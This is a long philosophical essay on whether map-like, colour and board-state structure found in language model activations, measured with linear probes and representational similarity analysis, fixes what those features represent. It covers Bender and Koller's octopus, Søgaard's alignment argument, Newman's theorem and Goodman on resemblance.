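# Structural resemblance between language model features and the world: what maps, timelines, colour spaces and board states show about content

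## Text-trained models and the question of what their features are about

Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text. Researchers can often work out roughly where cities lie from the internal activity of such a model as it processes the cities' names, although nobody showed the model a map or a photograph. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported this in 2023 for Meta's Llama-2 family of models, and found a similar ordering for the dates of historical events. Other groups have found that the internal states for colour words partly reflect how similar the colours are, and that the internal activity of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello tracks the state of the board.

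Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates two questions that these findings raise. The first is whether such models can represent anything, and the second is what they represent if they can. An arrangement of internal states that resembles the map of Europe could be about Europe, about what people think and write about Europe, or only about which words tend to occur together.

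### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; "statistical relationship", in Williams's example, might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far:

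P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1})

The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the training text. When the model gives that token a low probability, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the token slightly more probable next time. Developers repeat this over collections of text that often run to trillions of words. A model trained this way will put most of its probability on "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is". Some older models, such as BERT, learn to fill in a masked word instead, but this makes little difference to the question of content.

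Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a language model processes a token through a stack of layers. The token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then revises that vector based on other tokens in the passage. So "Warsaw" in a sentence about the uprising of 1944 and "Warsaw" in a sentence about the town in Indiana start with the same vector but end with different ones. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation vector. A layer with n units yields n numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space; in the smallest Llama-2 model, n is 4,096. The vectors for "country", "town" and "city" might lie close together in this space, and those for "income", "payment" and "costs" might form a cluster elsewhere. A feature here is a property that the activations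 encode, often as a direction along which the property increases. Feature geometry is the arrangement of the vectors for a set of items, including the distances and directions between them and the curves they form.

To find out whether latitude is such a feature, researchers fit a linear probe. They collect the activation vectors h for a large number of place names, look up the true latitudes in a gazetteer, and search for a list of coefficients w and a constant b such that

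w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the latitude of each place. Then they try the formula on names that they kept out of the fitting. That step matters, because a formula with thousands of coefficients can match almost anything it has already seen. If the formula gives about 52 degrees north for "Warsaw", and Warsaw was among the names held back, then a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector suffices to recover the city's latitude. The probe comes after the model's own training and changes nothing in the model. How accurate such probes are for places and dates, and how much of their success plain word associations explain, is a matter of its own.

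A good probe score shows only that an outside observer can recover the information from the model. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, points out that this need not establish that the model's own processing uses it. Showing use requires intervening on the model. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, after which the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. They also warn against a mistake in the opposite direction, the redescription fallacy, which is to reason that because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot have any more sophisticated capacity. Training shapes the model, but one has to look inside the model to find out what capacities it developed.

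A text-trained model, in the strict sense, is one whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text (or, for game models, move transcripts). The leading systems of 2026 do not fit this definition, since they take images and call external tools, and their developers tune them further on human judgements of their answers. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, hold that with this shift the old question about text "grows sharper rather than moot". In the case of maps, this is because a map-like arrangement is not very surprising in a model that has seen pictures of atlases, whereas in a text-only model whatever corresponds to the position of Warsaw must have come from words. Most of the evidence comes from small open models such as BERT, Pythia and Llama-2. Anyone can download their weights and so record their activations, but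 these models are far weaker than current commercial systems, and results on them do not automatically carry over.

### Content, error and three candidate targets

Philosophers call what a state is about its representational content. A state with content can get something wrong, which distinguishes it from a state that only carries information. For example, a map that puts Warsaw south of Kraków misrepresents where the cities are. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke without a fire doesn't misrepresent anything.

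It is hard to explain in physical terms how a state can misrepresent. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a neural state. If a state is about whatever reliably causes it, the frog's state is about flies-or-bees and is never wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this as the disjunction problem, which goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The usual solution is that evolution or learning has given the state a function, and an error occurs when the state fails to perform it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this with neurons in the first visual area of the brain, which natural selection shaped to detect edges. If they fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent.

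A function of this kind depends on history. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, "Swampman" is a perfect physical copy of a man, assembled by chance. The copy behaves just as the original would, but on the classical version of the theory its states have no content because it has no past. Language models do have a training history, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback among the processes that can fix a function.

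A further question is whether a feature represents the model's input or something beyond it. When someone looks at a mug, the state of their visual system depends on the pattern of light on the retina, which in turn depends on the mug. Content about the pattern of light would be proximal, and content about the mug distal. For a text-trained model, proximal content concerns words and their statistics, while distal content concerns things beyond the text, such as cities. The same question arises for models that take in images. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) observe in a post for the Brains Blog that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent anything more than patterns among pixels.

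A probe might recover coordinates close to Warsaw's real ones from a language model's activation vector for "Warsaw". The causal chain leading to that vector starts with the city's location, on the Vistula at about 52 degrees north and 21 degrees east. People live there, survey it and travel to it, and so form beliefs about where it is. In what they write, "Warsaw" appears near "Vistula" and "Łódź" more often than near "Lima", and training turns these statistics into a vector. The vector's target, meaning the domain it represents rather than merely resembles, could be the city's location, what people believe or say about that location, or the statistics of the word. Beliefs also lie outside the text, so content about them would be distal too, but it would be about human minds rather than Poland.

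When a city's location, people's beliefs about it and the use of its name all agree, a probe's accuracy cannot show which of them a vector represents. Cases where the vector is wrong about at least one of them can help to show this. The Warsaw Pact was a military alliance under Soviet leadership, and its name puts "Warsaw" near "Moscow" and "Soviet" in many documents. If this pulled the vector east, a probe that read the vector correctly might place Warsaw in Belarus. The vector would then be wrong about the city's location. It would also be wrong about people's beliefs, since hardly anyone who writes about the Pact thinks Warsaw is in Belarus, but it might still be accurate about usage. If instead every atlas had printed the same false latitude for a century and everyone believed it, a vector that matched the atlases would be wrong about the location but right about both beliefs and usage.

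Experiments can help explain a model's errors, within limits. Millière and Buckner describe a check for the grammatical case. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the researcher tests whether a probe classifies the activation as "plural", then shifts the activation towards "singular" and checks whether the model produces the correct verb. If it does, there is some reason to think that the model had misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the error. They add that the check presupposes a standard of correctness, which a theory of content has to supply beforehand. If shifting the vector for "Warsaw" westwards improved the model's answers, that would not by itself show whether the vector had misrepresented a city or a word.

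### The octopus

The best-known argument that models trained only on text cannot learn meaning comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. These intents concern something outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a learner given only forms sees one side of this relation and cannot learn the other, however much text it gets.

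Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable, which a hyper-intelligent octopus taps. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say on similar occasions, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful advice. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language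 model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story contains a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning. The prediction has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their retelling the castaways may never notice the switch. The claim about meaning does not depend on the octopus being found out, because an octopus that gives excellent advice on coconuts may still have only signals and relations among signals. Bender and Koller were writing about understanding language, but Williams notes that the story raises the same difficulty for internal representations. If A and B often reminisce about Poland, the octopus will learn that "Warsaw" goes with "Vistula", and it might even arrange its Polish place names in a pattern that matches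 the map. This would not persuade Bender and Koller, who accept that vectors capture similarity of meaning but regard it as only a weak reflection of actual meaning.

Cheng and Cotterell have since derived a mathematical limit in the same spirit. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, such as who is speaking and in what situation. The uncertainty about M that remains for someone who has only the utterance is

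H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

where H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that even a listener in the same situation would face, usually small, and I(M; C | U) is what the context would add. When there is a finite number k of possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the intended one from any representation of the utterance obeys

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(k − 1)

with H₂(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome of probability p. More training text does not raise this ceiling. "Warsaw refused" may concern the Polish government or the city council, and the two words do not settle which. Still, the theorem limits how well one can recover what a speaker meant on a given occasion. Where Warsaw lies varies little from one speaker to the next, so the result does not rule out a text-trained model whose vectors track the city's location.

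### Why structure looks like a way out

One reply to the octopus thought experiment is that content does need a causal link to the world, but text provides one. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that our own links to Aristotle run entirely through historical texts and testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same case with enriched uranium, which most people can think about despite never having been near it. Williams objects that people write "coconut" when no coconut is present, and write about absent, past and fictional coconuts, so the word is a poor signal of the object.

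Another reply, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that the meaning of a word comes largely from its role in a web of other concepts, and text is full of evidence about that web. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares the situation to a codebook in which a model can use text to recover which entries are similar and how they combine, but not what they contain. On this view, a web of relations still needs something to connect it to particular things in the world, such as Poland.

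Structural theories of representation hold that a set of internal states represents a domain at least partly because relations among the states match relations among the things in the domain. On a paper map, distances on the sheet correspond to distances on the ground. A clerk who had never left Lisbon could draw a fair map of Poland from railway timetables, because the map requires only the pattern of distances, which can be put into words in a way that direct contact with the place cannot. Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that language preserves such patterns at least roughly. Words for similar colours, for example, may occur together more often than words for dissimilar ones. A model that learns from these regularities could then end up with vectors whose arrangement matches the relations among colours or cities, without any experience of either.

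The same pattern appears at every link of the chain, which makes it hard to tell what the features are about. If the vectors for Polish cities match the map of Poland, they probably also match what people believe about Polish geography and how the names occur in print. Williams therefore allows that the match with the world may be a side effect, and that the model may rely only on a match with the statistics of language, which happen to resemble the world too. Almost all structural theorists think that resemblance alone doesn't settle content. They usually also require exploitation, meaning that the system uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

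## Structural correspondence and how it is measured

An activation vector is a list of numbers and looks nothing like a city. Hardly anyone now defends the very old view that an inner state represents a thing by first-order resemblance, which means sharing its properties, as a green state would share the colour of a green leaf.

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed looking for resemblance in the relations among internal states rather than in each state by itself. The internal state for a square need not be square, they wrote, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. In second-order isomorphism, as they called it, the similarities among internal states match the similarities among the things they stand for.

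Shepard and Chipman's test used the outlines of 15 US states. Participants judged how similar the two shapes were in each of the 105 possible pairs. In one condition they were given only the states' names and had to imagine the outlines, and in the other they saw the outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, and both followed visible properties of the shapes, such as straight or ragged borders. Shepard and Chipman could not observe the participants' internal representations, so they inferred how these were arranged from the judgements. With a language model, researchers can measure the distances between internal representations directly.

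A newer experiment, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, used photographs of natural scenes and their written captions. People's similarity judgements of the captions closely matched those of the pictures. The caption judgements also predicted other people's brain responses to the scenes, even when the people judging the captions had not yet seen the pictures. So a few words can convey much of how scenes resemble one another, at least to readers who have seen other scenes.

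### Isomorphism, homomorphism and Shea's formula

"Match" can mean several things. For example, the relation "lies north of" puts four cities in the order Berlin, Warsaw, Paris, Madrid. Suppose a system has an internal state for each city, and the relation between these states is "is more active than".

An isomorphism pairs states and cities one to one, with none left over on either side, such that one state is more active than another exactly when its city lies further north. Nicholas Shea's definition of structural correspondence is looser. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives it as follows: there is a function f that maps the internal states v onto the outside items h, and for all i and j

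V(v_i, v_j) ↔ H(f(v_i), f(v_j))

Here V is the internal relation and H the outside one. Every item needs at least one state, but two states may share an item. Artiga also gives a weaker, one-way condition, called homomorphism, which requires that if V holds between two states, then H holds between their items. Some small cases meet this condition but not the stronger one.

| Activity levels | Isomorphism | Shea's formula | One-way homomorphism |
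|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 4, Warsaw 3, Paris 2, Madrid 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, plus a second state for Warsaw at 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Berlin 3, Warsaw 3, Paris 2, Madrid 1 | no | no | yes |
| All four at 3 | no | no | yes |

The second state for Warsaw might belong to the Polish name, "Warszawa". It breaks the one-to-one pairing but not Shea's formula, since neither Warsaw state is more active than the other and Warsaw does not lie north of itself. If the second state had a level of 3.1, it would break the formula too. In the next row, the system does not distinguish Berlin from Warsaw. Whenever one state is more active than another, its city lies further north, but Berlin lies north of Warsaw without its state being more active, so only the one-way condition holds. That condition is weak. The system in the last row treats all four cities alike and still meets it, because no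 state is more active than another.

Maley (2026), in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, argues that isomorphism is too strict a requirement for structural representation. For example, a thermometer for 0 to 100 °C with 101 possible column heights, one centimetre apart, cannot give each temperature its own height, because there are many more than 101 temperatures in that range. Maley instead lets many temperatures share a height, as long as the height never falls when the temperature rises. This also means that a stopwatch that counts seconds and one that counts tenths of a second can represent the same time at different resolutions. If isomorphism were required, they would have to represent two different structures of time.

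Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, accepts the point. Mallory had used partial isomorphism, which leaves some items out but still pairs the rest one to one, and now calls this "a very strange condition" because it forbids redundancy. Maley and Mallory relax the one-to-one pairing in opposite directions. Maley maps the world to the representation and lets several temperatures share one height, while Mallory maps internal states to contents and lets several states share one content. An account of language models probably needs both allowances, because the vector for "Warsaw" changes from sentence to sentence although the city is the same, and two villages that the training text barely mentions may end up with nearly the same vector.

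Measured data need more slack still. A correspondence can be partial, covering only some items and relations: a road map leaves out most houses, and a model has a vector for "Atlantis", which has no latitude. It can also be approximate. Suppose that the relation of interest is "these two cities are closer together than those two". Four cities give six distances and so 15 comparisons, and a single reversal among the 15 breaks Shea's formula however well the others fit. Researchers therefore measure how good a correspondence is instead of asking whether one exists. (Some correspondence nearly always exists if one may choose the relations freely, which is a separate problem.)

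### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, turns Shepard and Chipman's idea into a score. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), where the difficulty was that a brain scan and a computer model have no units in common. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out three steps:

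1. Record the pattern of activity for each item.
2. Compute the distance between every two patterns and enter it in a table. One may use ordinary straight-line distance, or one minus the correlation between the patterns, which ignores differences in overall activity.
3. Correlate the entries with those of another table for the same items. If there is no reason to expect a straight-line relation between the two, use a rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the entries.

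The units don't affect the comparison, so a table of distances in kilometres can be compared with a table of distances between vectors of 4,096 numbers. In the following example, the distances in kilometres are real, but the activation distances are invented.

| Pair | Distance (km) | Activation distance | Rank by km | Rank by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin–Warsaw | 517 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
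| Paris–Berlin | 878 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,053 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 |
| Paris–Warsaw | 1,367 | 0.55 | 4 | 4 |
| Berlin–Madrid | 1,870 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| Warsaw–Madrid | 2,290 | 0.80 | 6 | 6 |

Paris–Berlin and Paris–Madrid have changed places, which is enough to break Shea's formula. With d for the difference between the two ranks of a pair, and n = 6 pairs, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94

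where 1 would be perfect agreement. To see whether chance could produce such a score, one shuffles the labels of the items and computes it again. There are 24 ways to attach four names to four vectors, and only the correct one reaches 0.94, so the probability of doing so well by luck is 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. No study of four cities could get below that.

The score is also less impressive than it looks because a model that only places the cities along a single line could beat the invented model. If the order is Warsaw, Berlin, Paris, Madrid, with gaps of 517, 878 and 1,053, the six distances along the line have exactly the same order as the real ones, and the rank correlation is 1. A test for a two-dimensional map needs many more cities, and they must not lie roughly in a row.

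RSA can also miss a map that is there. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared differences along perpendicular directions. If location accounts for a fiftieth of the squared distance between city vectors, and population, language and fame account for the rest, the table of distances will mostly reflect those three. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks trained on known tasks and finds that RSA can mislead in this way when some features drive the activations more than others.

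The table can also change when what the network does stays the same. If one layer doubles the activity along some direction and the next layer halves it, the output is unaffected but the distances measured after the first layer change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that when the inputs have symmetries, many internal arrangements perform the same function but yield different tables, and that continued training can make a network drift among them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that, in networks simple enough to analyse exactly, RSA reliably tracks function only where constraints on the solution force a unique table.

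Similar inputs can also raise the score. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even networks with random weights look alike if they receive the same pictures, because pictures that resemble each other still do so a layer later. On a related measure corrected for this, two random networks scored 0.43, while a trained network and its fine-tuned version scored 0.72. Spelling could have a similar effect with city names, since "New York" and "New Orleans" share a token before the model has processed anything.

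### Fitting a linear map and scoring it on held-out items

Instead of comparing tables, one can fit a linear probe to some of the place names, usually with a penalty on large weights, and see how well it predicts the latitudes of the held-out ones. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true latitude of a held-out city, ŷ the predicted one, and ȳ the average of the true ones. Suppose that the four cities are the held-out group. Their latitudes are about 52.5 for Berlin, 52.2 for Warsaw, 48.9 for Paris and 40.4 for Madrid, with an average of 48.5. A probe that predicts 51.5, 50.2, 49.9 and 43.4 makes errors of one, two, one and three degrees. The squared errors add up to 15, the squared distances from the average to about 95.5, and R² is 0.84. A probe that always gave the average would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

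Four cities would be far too few for the fitting itself, which takes hundreds or thousands of places.

A linear probe can easily recover location even when location accounts for only a fiftieth of the squared distances between vectors, because it can weight the few relevant directions and ignore the rest. For the same reason, a high R² is weak evidence about the arrangement as a whole. Kriegeskorte and Kievit make this point about classification, where very different geometries can all allow two classes of items to be told apart. A language model's city vectors could cluster by language and fame, with Lisbon nearer to São Paulo than to Madrid, and a probe might still recover every latitude.

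A single linear probe cannot recover some kinds of structure. Hue, for example, is an angle, so 359 degrees is almost the same hue as 1 degree. If hues lie on a circle in activation space, no weighted sum of activations can give the correct angle all the way round, but two linear probes, one for the angle's sine and one for its cosine, could together recover it.

The result also depends on which items are held out. If Kraków and Gdańsk were in the fitting group, a probe that detected only that a city is Polish would still place Warsaw within a degree or two of its true position. Holding out whole countries makes the test harder.

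### The same score for word associations

A researcher could also count how often the names in each pair occur in the same paragraph of a large collection of text. Suppose the counts, in the order of the table, are 480, 410, 330, 200, 140 and 60. If pairs that seldom occur together are treated as far apart, the order is the same as for kilometres, so the rank correlation with the activation distances is again 0.94. A survey in which people guessed the distances and got the order right would also score 0.94. The same vectors therefore match the real distances, the co-occurrence counts and people's beliefs equally well, and the correlation gives no reason to choose one over the others. A linear probe has the same problem, because the researcher decides what it has to predict. If the counts yield a map-like layout, a probe could be fitted to positions in that layout as easily as to latitude.

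Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a related problem the mimic effect. They took two systems. One compared items by the distance between their input features, and the other by the angle between them. The systems' tables correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles chosen so that distances and angles agreed. The tables from the same two systems did not correlate strongly for dogs and aeroplanes.

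The same group also trained image networks on pictures with an added cue that revealed the category. The networks came to rely on the cue and did much worse without it. When the similarities among the cues followed the right pattern, these networks still matched recordings from monkey visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did.

Philosophers made a similar point in the 1990s. Paul Churchland held that two people's concepts have similar meanings if they occupy similar positions relative to each person's other concepts. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore's reply that two spaces can have the same geometry but represent different things. One person may rate a dog "small" for size and "medium" for speed, while another rates it "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness. The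 dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of it differently.

One can look for cities on which the tables disagree. If Paris appeared with Madrid more often than with Berlin, the word counts would correlate perfectly with the invented activations, while the correlation for distances in kilometres would stay at 0.94. That would be some evidence that the vectors get their arrangement from the use of words, as they must in a model trained on text, but it would not show that they are about words. Similarly, a map that a tourist draws of Poland from memory is still a map of Poland, even if it places Kraków too far east and so may match the tourist's memory perfectly but the country only roughly.

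## Why a correspondence alone does not fix content

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks that structure may take a model most of the way to meaning. In two papers from 2022 and 2023 he argued that a model can learn what words refer to from raw text, with no pictures and nobody pointing at anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People talk together about things that they experience together. Someone describing a hike uses "mountain", "trail" and "camping", so these words end up close together in a language model's vector space.
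2. The way people's minds organise things is roughly isomorphic to the structure of the world.
3. Isomorphisms chain, so the model's vector space is roughly isomorphic to the world, or at least to how people perceive it.
4. A linear map can align two nearly isomorphic spaces, given few or no examples of which point goes with which.
5. Grounding a word just is having such a map from its vector to the thing, or to a perceptual representation of the thing.

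Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that contains a language model and a one-pixel camera. From talk shows alone, the model learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts and "yellow" and "turquoise" in rather different ones. Eventually its colour words form nearly the same pattern as the colours the camera registers, and it can match words to colours by aligning the two patterns. This requires an irregular pattern, because twelve hues evenly spaced on a circle would align equally well with their twelve words in 24 ways, counting rotations and reflections.

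He also tried the alignment on two real models, BERT and a network trained to classify photographs. After fitting a linear map to a few pairs of pictures and words, he applied it to new pictures. For about two thirds of them, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates. Random guessing would succeed about once in 790 tries.

That is good evidence for step 4. Step 3 is shakier, because two approximate isomorphisms, unlike two exact ones, don't always combine into another. If the distances between vectors correlate at 0.7 with people's similarity judgements, and the judgements correlate at 0.7 with physical distances, the correlation between vectors and physical distances could still lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1. But one can measure that correlation directly, so the main philosophical question is whether step 5 holds. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*,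 object that Søgaard pays too little attention to how people use language. A much older objection is that even if the vectors match the world, the match doesn't settle what they are about.

### Newman's theorem

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. We would know that some relation among events has a certain pattern, but not which relation it is. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this is close to knowing nothing, because any collection of things has some relation with that pattern, "provided there are the right number of them".

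The proof takes a few lines. Let B be a set of things with a relation S, and let A be any other set with the same number of members. Then there is a one-to-one map f from A onto B. Define a relation R on A by

R(x, y) exactly when S(f(x), f(y))

Now R holds between two members of A exactly when S holds between their partners in B, so the two systems are isomorphic. The proof uses only the size of A.

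We can pair a fork, a spoon, a knife and a ladle with Berlin, Warsaw, Paris and Madrid, in that order. If we define "outranks" so that the fork outranks the other three, the spoon outranks the knife and the ladle, and the knife outranks the ladle, then the utensils are isomorphic to the four cities ordered by "lies north of". The same procedure finds a map of Poland in any network with enough distinct states, including one with random weights. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is a problem for Russell because facts about the external world should have to be discovered, whereas here logic supplies everything except the number of things.

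*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the dispute. If Russell claims only that some relation has the pattern, his claim reduces to one about how many objects there are. If we know the pattern itself, we know something substantial about how the objects are related, but still not which objects they are. The findings on language models are closer to the second case. They show that one particular relation, distance between activation vectors, arranges city names somewhat like a map. This is a substantive discovery, but it does not determine what the arrangement represents.

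### Goodman on resemblance

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance is the wrong sort of relation to explain how pictures represent. Resemblance is symmetric, so the Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he doesn't represent the portrait. Hardly anything represents itself, although everything resembles itself. Resemblance is also widespread. A painting of a castle resembles other paintings more than it resembles any castle, but it still represents the castle. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on Goodman, also reports his point that there are many ways an object is and no artist can copy them all. So even an instruction to copy Warsaw faithfully leaves open which of the city's many relations to copy.

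Isomorphism does not fix content either, for the same reasons. If Llama-2's vectors for Polish cities were isomorphic to the cities, the cities would also be isomorphic to the vectors, but the cities do not represent the vectors. A second copy of Llama-2 on another computer matches the first perfectly, far better than Poland does, but neither copy represents the other.

Internal states therefore don't represent whatever they match best. If they did, error would also be almost impossible, because a tourist's map that puts Kraków too far east would count as an accurate map of the tourist's memory.

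### What a probe can fit

Linear probes have their own version of Newman's theorem. A probe with an intercept has d + 1 adjustable numbers: the d coefficients in w and the constant b. To match the labels of n places exactly, it has to solve n equations:

w · h_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, n

If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, which here means that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that the others span, then the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels. With the 4,096-dimensional vectors of the smallest Llama-2 model, a probe could reproduce the latitudes of 4,097 places without error. It could fit the same latitudes equally well if they were randomly reassigned among the places, or fit numbers that have nothing to do with location.

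Testing a probe on held-out items rules out arbitrary correspondences. A probe fitted to random labels can't predict the labels of new places, so its R² on them will be around 0 or lower. Newman's made-up relations fail in the same way, because someone who invents a ranking of cutlery has to decide by hand where a new whisk belongs. If a probe does well on held-out places, the vectors must contain some regularity that the labels share.

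The held-out items have to be new, though. Tests of grammar repeat the same words, so a probe may simply memorise each word's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" to "verb" without picking up anything about the word's role in the sentence. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabelling the whole text accordingly, and training the same kind of probe on the result. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

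The same check works for cities. If "Warsaw" occurs in fifty sentences and some of them are used to fit a probe, the probe can memorise that Warsaw goes with 52 degrees. A probe that memorises in this way will do equally well if each city is given a random latitude that stays the same in every sentence.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it one label throughout, so the best solution is pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that had looked highly selective on other evidence. The method scored about 94 per cent on the real labels and 74 per cent on the random ones, which would make it the least selective in the comparison. The problem is that a model's vectors can help with random labels, contrary to what control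 tasks assume, because a vector that identifies a word makes it possible to look up whatever label the word received.

Even a perfect control task can't show which of several correlated properties a representation encodes, because it only compares a probe's performance on real labels with its performance on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Northern cities tend to be cold, so a probe for average temperature would probably also do well on held-out cities and badly on random labels. A probe for where people believe the cities are might do the same.

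Researchers can design a control to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer if transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting how early a state comes. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

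For cities, the equivalent control would shuffle latitudes within each country, which would expose a probe that detects only the country. One could then shuffle them among cities whose names appear in similar contexts. But this approach is limited for a text-trained model, because everything its vectors contain about location came from the text. A control that held all the text's statistics fixed would leave nothing for the probe to find, whatever the vectors represent. Such controls can show only that a model has picked up more than some simple statistic, such as how often two names share a paragraph.

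### Accidental and derivative correspondence

Williams describes two ways in which a model's states could correspond to something in the world without representing it, one of which is coincidence. In his example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents the asteroids.

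Such coincidences are also a practical problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recounts a dispute over the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models converge on one geometry as they grow because they all approximate one reality. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues proved that chance correlations increase as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported matches between models disappeared, though some more local ones remained. Søgaard had also found that larger language models matched the photographs better, but his score depended on finding the right word for new pictures, which is hard to do by chance.

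A correspondence can also be derivative. The states match one structure, and that match explains what the system does, but the states also match a second structure because it resembles the first. For example, a clerk might file customers by postcode in a country where postcodes rise from the dry east to the wet west. The order of the files then also matches the order of rainfall. This is no coincidence, and a new customer's file will fit the pattern as well as the old ones do. But only the match with postcodes explains why the clerk finds files quickly.

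Testing on held-out items is a good way to detect accidental correspondences, since there is no reason to expect a newly discovered asteroid to fit the frog's brain. But it can't detect derivative correspondences, because they extend to new cases as reliably as the ones they derive from. Williams's worry is that a language model's correspondence with the world may be derivative, holding only through the statistics of text, so high scores on held-out cities or colours do not bear on it.

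### Natural and causally active relations

Newman anticipated the obvious reply that made-up relations shouldn't count. Suppose that a structure requires one thing to be related to each of three others, which are unrelated among themselves. If we call the things a, α, β and γ, the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" has exactly this pattern. It is not just a list of pairs, so one would have to exclude it as trivial rather than unreal, but Newman saw no way to rank unknown relations by importance.

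Language models are an easier case than Russell's unperceived events because researchers can examine the relations both in the model and in the world. Søgaard (2025) relies on this in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. He replies to Newman that the relation among vectors is fixed in advance as cosine distance, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths, and that the relations in a world model must be interpretable. He adds that the match is a homomorphism at best, so the problems of isomorphism don't arise. But a homomorphism is easier to find than an isomorphism, so this last point weakens his case. Fixing cosine distance is not enough either, because one could assign the same distances to the items in the cutlery drawer. Fixing an interpretable relation in the world as well, such as distance in kilometres, does answer Newman. But journey times, people's estimates of distance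 and counts of shared paragraphs are also interpretable, so requiring interpretability doesn't settle which of these relations the vectors represent.

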